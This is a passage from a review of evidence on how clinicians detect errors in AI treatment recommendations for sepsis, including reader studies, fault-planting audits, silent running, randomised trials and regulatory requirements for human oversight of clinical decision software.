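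The doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. Doctors looked at the explanations 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice. That difference could easily be chance, and the team says it had too few doctors to detect a real one. Doctors also did not look back at the chart or the monitor significantly more often after unsafe advice.

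An extreme dose is easy to recognise, so the doctors may not have needed an explanation. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether explanations would help with a subtle error, for which a doctor might have to work out why the system gave its advice.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, used real advice from the AI Clinician. They gave 86 intensive-care doctors 16 written cases each, the first four for practice, and asked for doses for the next hour. Again, the doctors judged single recommendations. Each doctor worked under four conditions:

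| What the doctor saw besides the patient's data | Average difference in fluid (mL per hour) | Average difference in vasopressor (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| Doses other doctors had given similar patients | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation and its five most important variables | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI advice clearly changed what doctors prescribed, and the list of variables added nothing. The effect of other doctors' doses was not statistically significant. The team concludes that AI advice influenced doctors more than their peers did, but it compared each condition only with the baseline, not with the other conditions, and 70 is close to 90. The study also can't show whether the changes were good for patients, because nobody knows the right doses.

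Doctors rated the usefulness of the list at about 2 out of 5, and those who rated it higher did not follow the advice more closely. Some complained that the variables made no physiological sense. This is not surprising, because the researchers chose the variables on which the patient was closest to the average of their group in the AI Clinician. The list explained why the patient belonged to that group, but not why the AI Clinician recommended the dose.

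The mismatch between ratings and behaviour is another reason to distrust surveys like the one in which practitioners preferred trees to boxes.

### Wrong advice about antidepressants

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 US clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. Five experts had rated 24 drugs for each patient as a best choice (1), a fair choice (0.5) or a worst choice (0). Each clinician decided five cases alone and twelve with a single highlighted recommendation. The recommendation was a best choice in eight of those twelve cases and, by design, a worst choice in the other four. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

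| What the clinician saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No advice | 0.357 |
| Correct advice | 0.384 |
| Wrong advice without an explanation | 0.298 |
| Wrong advice with an empty explanation | 0.311 |
| Wrong advice with prescribing rules of thumb | 0.327 |
| Wrong advice with four facts about the patient that supposedly led to it | 0.262 |

Overall, wrong advice lowered the score from 0.357 to 0.299, while correct advice did not raise it significantly. Clinicians did worst when wrong advice came with facts about the patient, and this was the only version that differed significantly from no advice. But the four versions did not differ significantly from each other, so the study does not show that the explanation made wrong advice more harmful.

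The rules of thumb, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia, resemble lines of a readable policy. Clinicians who saw wrong advice alongside such rules scored closest to those who saw no advice. This is mildly encouraging, but the difference could be due to chance.

Clinicians felt almost as confident after wrong advice (3.62 out of 5) as they did with no advice (3.67), so they would have had little reason to ask for help.

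In this experiment, clinicians lost more points by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. A clinician who followed correct advice would score 1, but the average among those given it was 0.384, a loss of about 0.62 per case. Wrong advice lowered scores by about 0.06. Answers were scored against the five experts' choices, and the low scores without advice suggest that many psychiatrists disagreed with those experts. The researchers also said that each recommendation came from a different system, so clinicians could not build trust in any one of them.

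Clinicians who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning followed the advice in 5% of cases, compared with 34% for those who knew nothing about it. Clinicians with greater familiarity scored slightly lower and were slightly more confident. A clinician who knows about machine learning will not necessarily be a better reviewer.

### A simple model that anyone could read

None of these clinicians saw a readable rule. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested simple models, but on lay people. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model that calculated a weighted sum. In its simplest version, the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some people saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price, but the predictions were the same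 for both groups. People who saw the weights could read the whole rule, but their task was to judge one prediction at a time.

Most of the apartments were ordinary, but one had one bedroom and three bathrooms, to test whether people would notice a bad prediction. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's prediction, although they are of little use to someone with one bedroom. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the model's weights gave estimates closer to this inflated price than those who didn't see them. The second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole United States, had the same result.

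People who saw the two-variable model understood it better than the others and were the best at predicting its output, but they corrected its large error less. Many reviews of readable policies stop once clinicians say they understand the rule, and this result suggests that understanding a rule is not enough to ensure that they correct its errors.

The researchers suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model. This time, seeing the weights did not make them worse at correcting the errors. The third experiment differed from the first two in other ways, such as a shorter training phase, so the early estimates may not fully explain the different result.

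The fourth experiment gives stronger evidence, because the researchers randomly chose which of its 800 participants got a warning about the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights did worse again without the warning, but the difference essentially disappeared when they got it. However, the warning told people exactly where to look, and a team reviewing a treatment policy doesn't know beforehand where its faults are.

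The researchers had found the weak spot by reading the model's weights. They could see that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they chose the unusual apartments accordingly. They say this would have been harder with a black box. So the same few weights helped experts who were looking for a fault but not lay people who were pricing one apartment after another. The experts' task was close to a pre-use review, but they had also built the model, and nobody measured how many faults they missed.

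### How far the result carries over to clinicians

Clinicians know far more about patients than most people know about apartment prices, and they have more reason to be careful than study participants who earned between $1 and $2.50. A tree or list may also be less distracting than a set of weights because it requires no arithmetic. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that results may differ for experts, for medicine and for rule lists.

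Other differences make the problem more likely in a hospital. Each apartment had eight recorded features, while an intensive-care patient has dozens. The lay participants also learned the true price of each apartment during training, so they could see how far off the model was. Doctors don't find out how a patient would have responded to a treatment they did not give.

The result therefore probably applies to a doctor using a readable rule at the bedside, who can easily overlook an unusual patient while following the rule's conditions. It applies less directly to a review done before the rule is used, because there is no patient to overlook. But a team that only reads the rule may never think of the patient for whom it fails, which is a good reason to also use test cases of unusual patients.

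The third experiment also supports the earlier advice that reviewers write down the treatment they expect before they see the recommendation. In the simulated ward, every doctor prescribed before the recommendation appeared. That may be one reason they resisted bad recommendations better than the clinicians choosing antidepressants, who saw the patient and the recommendation together. The extreme doses are probably a bigger reason.

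### Good advice that looks wrong

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 24 intensive-care clinicians thought aloud while treating four patients from old records. For three of the patients, they saw advice from a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician. The researchers chose moments when the advice differed from what doctors had most often done for similar patients. The clinicians judged individual recommendations, and nobody knew which were right.

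Clinicians who saw the AI's advice chose the treatment it recommended about 42% of the time. Those who had not seen the advice chose the same treatment 33% of the time, so most of the agreement was coincidence. The study is too small to show that the 9-point difference was a real effect. Less of the advice was unfamiliar than the study's design suggests, because in two of the four cases most senior doctors working without advice chose what the AI recommended. Explanations made the advice seem more useful, but clinicians did not follow it more often.

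Seven of the 24 clinicians never let the advice affect their decisions, and two accepted at least part of it every time. Three either followed it fully or ignored it, depending on the case. The other twelve chose which parts to follow. They might follow the advice on fluid but not on vasopressors, or start one treatment now and delay the other for two hours. This can produce a combination of treatments that neither the policy nor the doctor would have chosen alone. The policy's estimated value does not apply to such combinations, because off-policy evaluation assumes that doctors follow the policy's recommendations.

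Some objections were sound. The system sometimes recommended 75 mL of fluid over four hours, and one clinician said they had never ordered so little. The developers had sorted past doses, many of which were very small, into groups of equal size, and this produced the 75 mL dose. The clinician had therefore noticed a flaw in how the developers set up the problem. Others wanted to examine the patient for information missing from the records, for example by raising the legs to see whether blood pressure responds to more fluid.

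Other objections showed only that the advice was unfamiliar. Eight clinicians expected the system to repeat the guidelines. One rejected advice to start a vasopressor, saying, "We never jump straight to vasopressors." Standard care does give fluid first, but the evidence for this order is very weak, so departing from it is not necessarily a mistake.

Clinical plausibility can't settle such cases, because clinicians judge plausibility by comparing advice with current practice, and both improvements and errors depart from it. Bayes' rule shows how much a doctor's objection should change a team's opinion of a line:

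$$\frac{P(\text{better}\mid\text{objection})}{P(\text{worse}\mid\text{objection})}=\frac{P(\text{objection}\mid\text{better})}{P(\text{objection}\mid\text{worse})}\times\frac{P(\text{better})}{P(\text{worse})}$$

"Better" and "worse" mean better or worse for patients than current practice. Suppose ten lines of a policy depart from current practice, of which two are better and eight are worse. If doctors object to 90% of each kind, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the odds that a line they object to is better are still 2 to 8. Their objections therefore don't help the team decide which lines to keep.

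An objection that names a specific danger is more informative. Suppose doctors can describe how the treatment would cause harm, such as fluid building up in the lungs, for half of the worse lines but only a tenth of the better ones. For a line that draws such an objection, the odds of being better rather than worse fall from 1:4 to 1:20. A team that rejects every unfamiliar line would remove all eight worse ones, but also both improvements, and would be left with current practice.

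A current trial could favor familiar treatment plans in this way. In *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS*, Angeli Gazola, Bishop and colleagues (2025) plan to show 350 critical care clinicians nine written cases each. (ARDS is a severe form of lung failure.) Each case includes either the treatment plan the patient received or one from an AI system, chosen at random. The clinicians guess where the plan came from and rate its safety. If they cannot tell the AI plans from the real ones, the team will treat this as a strong sign that the system is safe and appropriate.

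The test can detect plans that no doctor would write, but a system could pass it by repeating mistakes that doctors share, or fail it because it had found a better treatment. The clinicians again judge single plans. The trial, registered as NCT07025096, began in December 2025 and, according to a copy of its registry entry on Syfrah (2025), was due to finish in May 2026. No results seem to have appeared yet.

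### No test of a whole treatment policy

We found no published experiment in which clinicians reviewed a whole sparse treatment policy with known faults. A hospital would need such an experiment to know how much protection it gets from reviewing a policy before use.

The closest work with doctors concerns readable models that predict risk. Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, showed doctors the curves of such a model and asked whether statements about them were true. The doctors got 83% right and mostly felt certain of their answers. Guessing would give 50%, so if they guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew about 66% of the answers. Their understanding depended on how complicated the curves were. The study tested whether doctors understood a whole model, and the apartment experiments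 give reason to doubt that people who understand a model will also notice its errors.

In later work, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) had clinicians inspect an interpretable model that predicts which patients will return to intensive care within three days. They point out that few studies involve clinicians in this way.

More recent research still measures clinicians' opinions. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (2026), Jung, Zerlik and colleagues showed four doctors and four nurses a prototype that explains advice on ventilator settings. One explanation was a set of simplified rules that approximate the system. The doctors found the detailed explanations useful, while the nurses found them too detailed. The study did not test whether anyone could spot a bad setting.

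| Study | Participants | What they judged | Errors known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* | 38 doctors | Single doses | Yes, extreme ones |
| Nagendran and colleagues | 86 doctors | Single doses | No |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 220 clinicians | Single drug choices | Yes |
| *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* | 24 clinicians | Single treatment decisions | No |
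| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | 3,800 lay people | Single predictions, some with the whole model visible | Yes |
| Hegselmann and colleagues | Doctors | Statements about a whole risk model | No |

The asthma rule and the review of the low-blood-pressure policy show that readers sometimes find faults when they can see a whole model, but they don't show how many faults readers miss. To estimate the number missed, researchers would have to plant errors in a policy and count how many readers find.

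Until someone does this, a team should not use the 83% from the simulated ward to estimate how well it will review a policy. The team might do better, because it has more time and can compare one line with another, or worse, because the faults of a learned policy are often less obvious than a massive overdose.

Adding reviewers helps only with faults that some of them can see. If each reviewer caught 83% of faults independently, three would together catch 99.5%. But clinicians with the same training tend to find the same recommendations plausible. Suppose 10% of faults look sensible to all of them, and each reviewer independently catches 92% of the rest. One reviewer would catch about 83% of all faults, but three would together catch only 90%, and a fourth would add almost nothing.

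## Organising the review and deciding what the policy may be used for

The members of a review team should know different things, because a fourth reviewer with the same training as the first three adds little. For a blood pressure policy, a workable team is two intensive-care doctors, a bedside nurse, a pharmacist, a statistician and a data specialist who knows the hospital's records. The nurse knows how often staff can change a dose in practice, and whether they chart it at once or at the end of the shift. The pharmacist knows the maximum doses, the drug interactions and what the ward stocks. One of the doctors should come from another hospital, because colleagues tend to share habits. The policy's developers should answer questions but not vote.

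### The order of work

Some faults make all later work pointless, and early information can sway later judgement, so the order matters:

1. The data specialist and a clinician compare a few charts with the prepared data (the timeline check). A serious fault here stops the review, because it can affect every line.
2. The clinicians read a description of each patient group without the recommendation. They write down what they would do and what else they would want to know.
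3. Everyone reads the policy alone and writes down any objections, naming the harm they expect.
4. The statistician presents the number of patients on each treatment, the effective sample sizes, the hazard tests and the strength of hidden factor that could explain each result.
5. The clinicians read charts from each leaf.
6. The team meets and decides on each line.

Reviewers should see the estimated benefit late, because someone who hears that a line cuts deaths by 13 points may start looking for reasons to believe it. At the meeting, the chair should read out the written objections without names before anyone speaks, so that the group doesn't drop a junior doctor's objection just because a consultant disagrees.

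### How six clinicians shaped a study of appendicitis

*An Approach for Combining Clinical Judgment with Machine Learning* (Moler-Zapata, Hutchings and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure in which clinicians recorded their views before they saw any results. The study compared emergency surgery for appendicitis with alternatives such as antibiotics in 24,312 English patients, all with at least two long-term conditions. Trials had included few such patients. To reduce confounding, the team used differences in how readily hospitals operate, whatever the patient's condition.

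Four surgeons, an intensive-care doctor and an anaesthetist separately rated 28 conditions as low, medium or high priority, based on how much each might influence the choice of treatment or its effect. Nine conditions averaged at least "medium", and the team dropped one of them, stroke, because too few patients had it. Because the six had not discussed the conditions first, the team could measure how much their opinions differed. Their agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which the team calls fair to good.

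An algorithm then searched more than 500 candidate variables for anything the clinicians had overlooked. The only individual condition it added was hepatitis B, but it also picked out several combinations, including some with high blood pressure, which the clinicians had not prioritised.

Over 90 days, patients spent an average of 4.6 more days alive and out of hospital if they did not have emergency surgery (95% interval 2.7 to 7.0). Across 48 groups, the estimates ranged from 21.2 days more for patients with heart failure and kidney disease to 10.4 days fewer for those with cancer and high blood pressure (interval 29.8 days fewer to 9.1 more).

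Each clinician then went through the results with at least two of the researchers in a 30- to 60-minute meeting. The clinicians found the main results plausible but pointed out that the records did not show cancer stage, diabetes type or whether high blood pressure was under control. They also asked to see the number of patients and the share on each treatment next to every estimate.

A hospital could copy the study's separate ratings, individual meetings and written notes. The study is a weaker model for an independent review, because all six clinicians were co-authors and nobody tested whether they could spot a wrong result. Moler-Zapata and colleagues also say the estimates are too uncertain to support firm recommendations for individual groups.

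### Planting faults to measure the reviewers

A hospital has to measure for itself how many faults its reviewers find in a whole policy. The statistician can take three other trees that scored almost as well as the candidate and plant four faults in each. In step 3, the reviewers read all four trees without knowing which is the candidate or how many faults there are. The statistician leaves the candidate unchanged, so no planted fault can end up in the hospital's software.

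The faults should resemble those that learned policies really contain, such as:

- no treatment for the patients with the lowest blood pressure
- a drug for patients who should not get it
- a leaf that mixes two very different kinds of patients
- a threshold that only marks the point where doctors changed their treatment

A massive overdose would be too easy. The statistician should also count objections to unaltered lines as false alarms.

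If the team finds 9 of the 12 faults, its detection rate is 75%, but the 95% interval runs from 43% to 95%. A hospital that reviews several policies can combine the results for a more precise figure. With so many faulty lines, reviewers may become more suspicious than in an ordinary review, and the rate would then overstate how well they normally detect faults.

Separate reading allows another estimate, of how many real faults remain. Suppose one doctor finds $n_A$ = 6 real faults in the candidate, another finds $n_B$ = 5, and $m$ = 3 are on both lists. If the two work independently and all faults are equally easy to find, the estimated total is

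$$\hat N=\frac{n_A\,n_B}{m}=\frac{6\times 5}{3}=10$$

They have found eight different faults, so about two remain. This estimate is a rough minimum because both doctors tend to notice the obvious faults, which makes $m$ larger and the estimated total too small. The calculation also leaves out faults that no reader can see, such as confounding by something missing from the records.

### How long a review takes

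The table gives estimated working times for reviewing an eight-leaf tree and a policy with 750 patient states, the same number as the AI Clinician. The minutes are assumptions, and a hospital should replace them with its own figures after a first review.

| Task | Assumed time per leaf or state | 8 leaves | 750 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write down the expected treatment | 4 clinicians, 5 minutes each | 2.7 hours | 250 hours |
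| Read the line and the data behind it | 6 people, 10 minutes each | 8 hours | 750 hours |
| Read charts | 10 charts, 12 minutes each | 16 hours | 1,500 hours |
| Discuss and decide | 6 people, 15 minutes each | 12 hours | 1,125 hours |
| Total | | about 39 hours | 3,625 hours |

Each member needs about a working day on average to review the eight-leaf tree. Reading the three trees with planted faults adds 32 hours. The data specialist and the statistician also need perhaps a week each for the timelines and the evaluation, whatever the size of the policy.

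The larger policy would take more than two working years, and the meetings alone would occupy all six people for five weeks. Ten minutes per state is also optimistic, because the states are hard to interpret. The team could review only the 237 states where doctors had rarely or never made the recommended choice, but that would still take about 1,150 hours. Checking a random sample is quicker but much less reassuring. If the team finds no fault in 30 randomly chosen states, about 70 of the 750 could still be faulty.

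A short policy makes a complete review practical. It saves less work if its leaves are broad, because ten charts may not represent a leaf with several kinds of patients.

### Rejecting, restricting or amending the policy

The team should agree on the grounds for each decision before it sees the results. It should reject a policy if the data contain a fault that affects most lines, if the reward leaves out something essential, or if small changes to the reward produce very different advice. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, regards such sensitivity to the reward as a sign that the developers have not defined the problem properly. A rejected policy can still suggest a question for research.

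If only some leaves are sound, the team can restrict the policy to those and write "doctor decides" in the others. Leaving the decision to the doctor suits a leaf with very few treated patients or one where a plausible hidden factor could explain the result. The statistician then has to evaluate the restricted policy, because the original estimate may have come mostly from the removed leaves.

Amending a line means changing its condition or treatment. Reviewers might add "not bleeding" to a line about vasopressors, or replace an odd threshold with one from a guideline. As Zhao also advises, firm clinical exclusions belong in the rule itself, not only in the reward as penalties.

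A team can approve a policy for silent running or for a trial without approving it for routine care. Old records and a careful reading should rarely be enough to approve routine use of a line that changes treatment in life-threatening illness. Zhao suggests requiring more evidence when a policy's effects are more immediate and irreversible. By that standard, a reminder to repeat a lactate test needs much less evidence than a change of vasopressor.

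### Why an amended rule needs new patients

Every amendment that a team tests on the same patients gives chance another opportunity. Suppose the team tries ten amendments, none of which makes any difference to patients, and each estimate has a standard error of 2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will on average appear to be

$$1.54\times 2=3.1\ \text{points}$$

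better than the original. In practice the versions share patients and much of their advice, so the exaggeration is usually smaller, but it still favours whichever version the team keeps.

The statistician should therefore set aside patients whose records neither the developers nor the reviewers have seen. With 3,000 such patients, the team could evaluate three rounds of amendments, each on a different 1,000 patients. Patients admitted after the period covered by the original data are the best choice, because their records also show whether practice has changed.

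The policy can still drift towards what the team already believed, even with fresh data. Suppose the learned policy differs from the team's written expectations for 300 of 1,000 past patients. In each round, the reviewers find half of the remaining differences unconvincing and replace the policy's recommendations with their own. After three rounds, about 38 differences remain, and the policy matches the team's original expectations for 96% of patients.

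The result may be a good protocol, but the hospital could have written most of it without an algorithm. The original evaluation no longer supports it, and the clinicians' approval is weak evidence because they are approving their own opinion. After each round, the statistician can measure this drift by reporting how many patients would still get different treatment from what the team wrote down in step 2.

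To slow the drift, the team can require a specific reason for every amendment, such as a particular danger, an error in the data or a missing variable. "We would not do this" is not enough. If an unfamiliar rule is supported by good data and nobody can identify a harm, the team should consider a trial before deleting it.

### Running silently beside normal care

In silent running, the software produces recommendations for current patients, but the staff treating them do not see the advice. This shows how the policy works with live data, including how often an input is missing or arrives too late. When a doctor's choice differs from the recommendation, reviewers can also ask about it the same day, whereas old notes may not explain the reason.

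Silent running cannot show whether patients would do better on the policy, because they all get usual care. Testing a leaf that few patients reach can also take a long time. If a unit admits 100 patients with sepsis a month and 5% of them reach the leaf, seeing 30 such patients takes six months. Before silent running starts, the team should decide which findings would end it, such as a dangerous recommendation or too many missing inputs.

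The AI Clinician's developers planned to study it in two stages, according to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*. In the first, researchers would compare the system's advice with doctors' decisions without showing it to the doctors on duty. In the second, they would show clinicians the advice and assess whether the clinicians found it acceptable. The study, in two British hospital trusts, received a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022. The registry entry *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* gives a planned enrolment of only 15 patients, which can reveal technical problems but not rare dangers. Even if none of the 15 got a dangerous recommendation, the true share of patients who would get one could still be as high as 18%.

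The next study, XP2, would run the system in real time at the bedside in four intensive-care units, with senior doctors as its only users. Veeva describes it as preparation for a large randomised trial of patient outcomes. The study excludes patients who are not for full active care or whom doctors do not expect to survive 24 hours. This removes many dying patients, a group that distorts comparisons in the old records. Doctors can apply the exclusion at the bedside, but the old records often lack the information needed to do so.

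XP2 was due to finish in June 2023. A copy of the entry that Veeva also carries, retrieved in June 2026, lists the trial's status as unknown and its last update as February 2023. Sykes writes for Imperial College, in *AI partnership with California children's hospital set to transform patient care*, that the college's work on sepsis and ventilation reached trials in London hospitals, but gives no results. There seem to be no published results from XP1 or XP2. Imperial is now training a version for children on about 56,000 records from Britain and California.

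### Testing the policy in a randomised trial

Randomised trials of any decision software are rare in intensive care. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, found ten up to November 2025, covering about 100,000 patients. Five of them tested AI. In eight of the ten, the software improved some part of the care process, such as how early staff recognised that a patient was getting worse. Only two reported lower mortality, and both tested systems that predict or warn of illness rather than recommend treatment.

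AI dosing is further along in diabetes. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (2025) reports a trial in which either software or senior specialists set insulin doses for 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes for five days. Glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the software and 73.6% with the specialists. The difference was 2.7 percentage points, with an interval from −2.7 to 8.0. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a result up to 6 points worse than the specialists', so the software met this criterion. Adverse events did not differ significantly between the groups.

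This is good evidence that dosing software can match specialists over a few days, though it is less clear whether this system learned its policy from records of ordinary care. A small trial was enough because glucose responds within hours. A sepsis trial needs about 2,900 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 40% to 35%. If the policy changes treatment for only one in five of the patients enrolled, the average effect shrinks to 1 percentage point and the trial needs about 75,000 patients. The trial should therefore enrol only patients whose treatment would change. With a readable policy, staff can identify these patients from the conditions on the path to a leaf.

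A readable rule also creates a problem for a trial, because doctors can remember it and apply it to patients in the comparison group. Randomising whole hospitals largely avoids this. VASSPR, the trial that found no benefit from starting vasopressin early, is a good model. University of Aberdeen's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial* describes randomising whole hospital groups and having them use the earlier and later vasopressin strategies at different times. According to Biotech Hunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, one strategy recommended adding vasopressin once the other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, and the other recommended adding it at 0.4.

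These thresholds did not come from an algorithm, but the same trial design could be used to test a rule from a learned tree. The thresholds lie on either side of the median doses at which the OVISS policy (0.20) and doctors (0.37) started the drug. The trial's results have since appeared in JAMA, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026).

Randomising hospitals requires more patients, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. With $m$ patients per hospital and a correlation of $\rho$ between their outcomes, the number needed grows by a factor of

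$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

For 100 patients and a correlation of 0.01, that is about 2. Having each hospital use both strategies recovers part of the loss.

A recent trial also tested an approach close to the AI Clinician's general preference for less fluid and more vasopressor. *ARISE FLUIDS* (Morgenstern, 2026) appraises this randomised comparison of restricted fluids and early vasopressors with larger volumes of fluid. Clinicians commenting on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal, apparently on the same trial, report no difference in 90-day mortality, though one says that several lesser outcomes favoured early vasopressors. The trial did not test patient-by-patient treatment choices like the AI Clinician's, so it does not establish whether the AI Clinician works.

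No randomised trial measuring patient outcomes under a learned sepsis policy seems to have finished by the end of 2026. Anyone planning one should decide in advance how to handle cases where doctors override the advice. Zhao points out that a trial tests the policy and its users together. If doctors follow the advice half the time, a true benefit of 5 points may appear as about 2.5, and the trial would need roughly four times as many patients to detect it.

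### What to repeat after retraining

A hospital should keep the approved version fixed and treat every retrained version as a new candidate. The data specialist can run both versions on the same past patients and list everyone whose treatment would change. Even if the list is short, the team should read those patients' charts, because they may all be of one unusual kind.

If a revised tree differs only in the treatment at one leaf, the clinicians can review just that leaf. A new first question changes which patients are in every leaf, so the team has to repeat the whole review. This may happen often if the first question is as unstable as it was in the Boston vasopressor tree.

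After any retraining, the statistician should repeat the hazard tests, the patient counts and the evaluation on fresh patients. If the record system or the preparation code has changed, the team should also repeat the timeline check, even if the rule's wording is the same. If reviewers remember the old planted faults, the team should plant new ones for them.

Using the policy also changes the data for the next version. If doctors follow a line for 95 of every 100 patients in a leaf, only five get the alternative, and those five are probably unusual. Later records will contain little evidence about whether the line was right. The hospital should store the policy version, the recommendation, the doctor's choice and the reason for any override.

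Between versions, Zhao recommends monitoring how often the policy gives each recommendation, outcomes in different patient groups, overrides and data quality. A marked change should lead to a new review or a return to previous practice. For example, if the share of patients in one leaf doubles in a month, the mix of patients may have changed, or a laboratory may have started reporting lactate in different units.

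### Rules in the United States and the European Union

US law exempts some decision software from regulation as a medical device. One condition, set in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, is that health professionals can independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it when they treat an individual patient. The Food and Drug Administration explains how it reads the Act's conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, a non-binding guidance document that it revised in January 2026. The agency asks developers to describe the inputs, logic, underlying data and validation results in plain language, and to tell the user about missing patient information.

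A short rule with patient counts for each leaf makes such a description much easier to write. But readability alone is not enough to qualify for the exemption. The agency treats software for time-critical decisions as a device, partly because clinicians may have no time to review the basis for its recommendations. A policy for when to start a vasopressor in septic shock would probably count as this kind of software, however short the policy is.

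In the European Union, the AI Act generally treats medical AI as high-risk, as *Artificial intelligence in critical care medicine* notes. For medical devices, this applies to software that needs an outside body's assessment before sale, which would normally include a commercial product that recommends sepsis treatment. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

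- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore or reverse its advice
- stop it safely

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so a hospital should check the consolidated text for the date in force.

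The US condition and Article 14 both concern the people who use the software to treat patients, so a committee cannot meet either requirement for them by approving a rule beforehand. The hospital still has to show staff the rule and its limits at the bedside, train them to question it and give them an easy way to override it.
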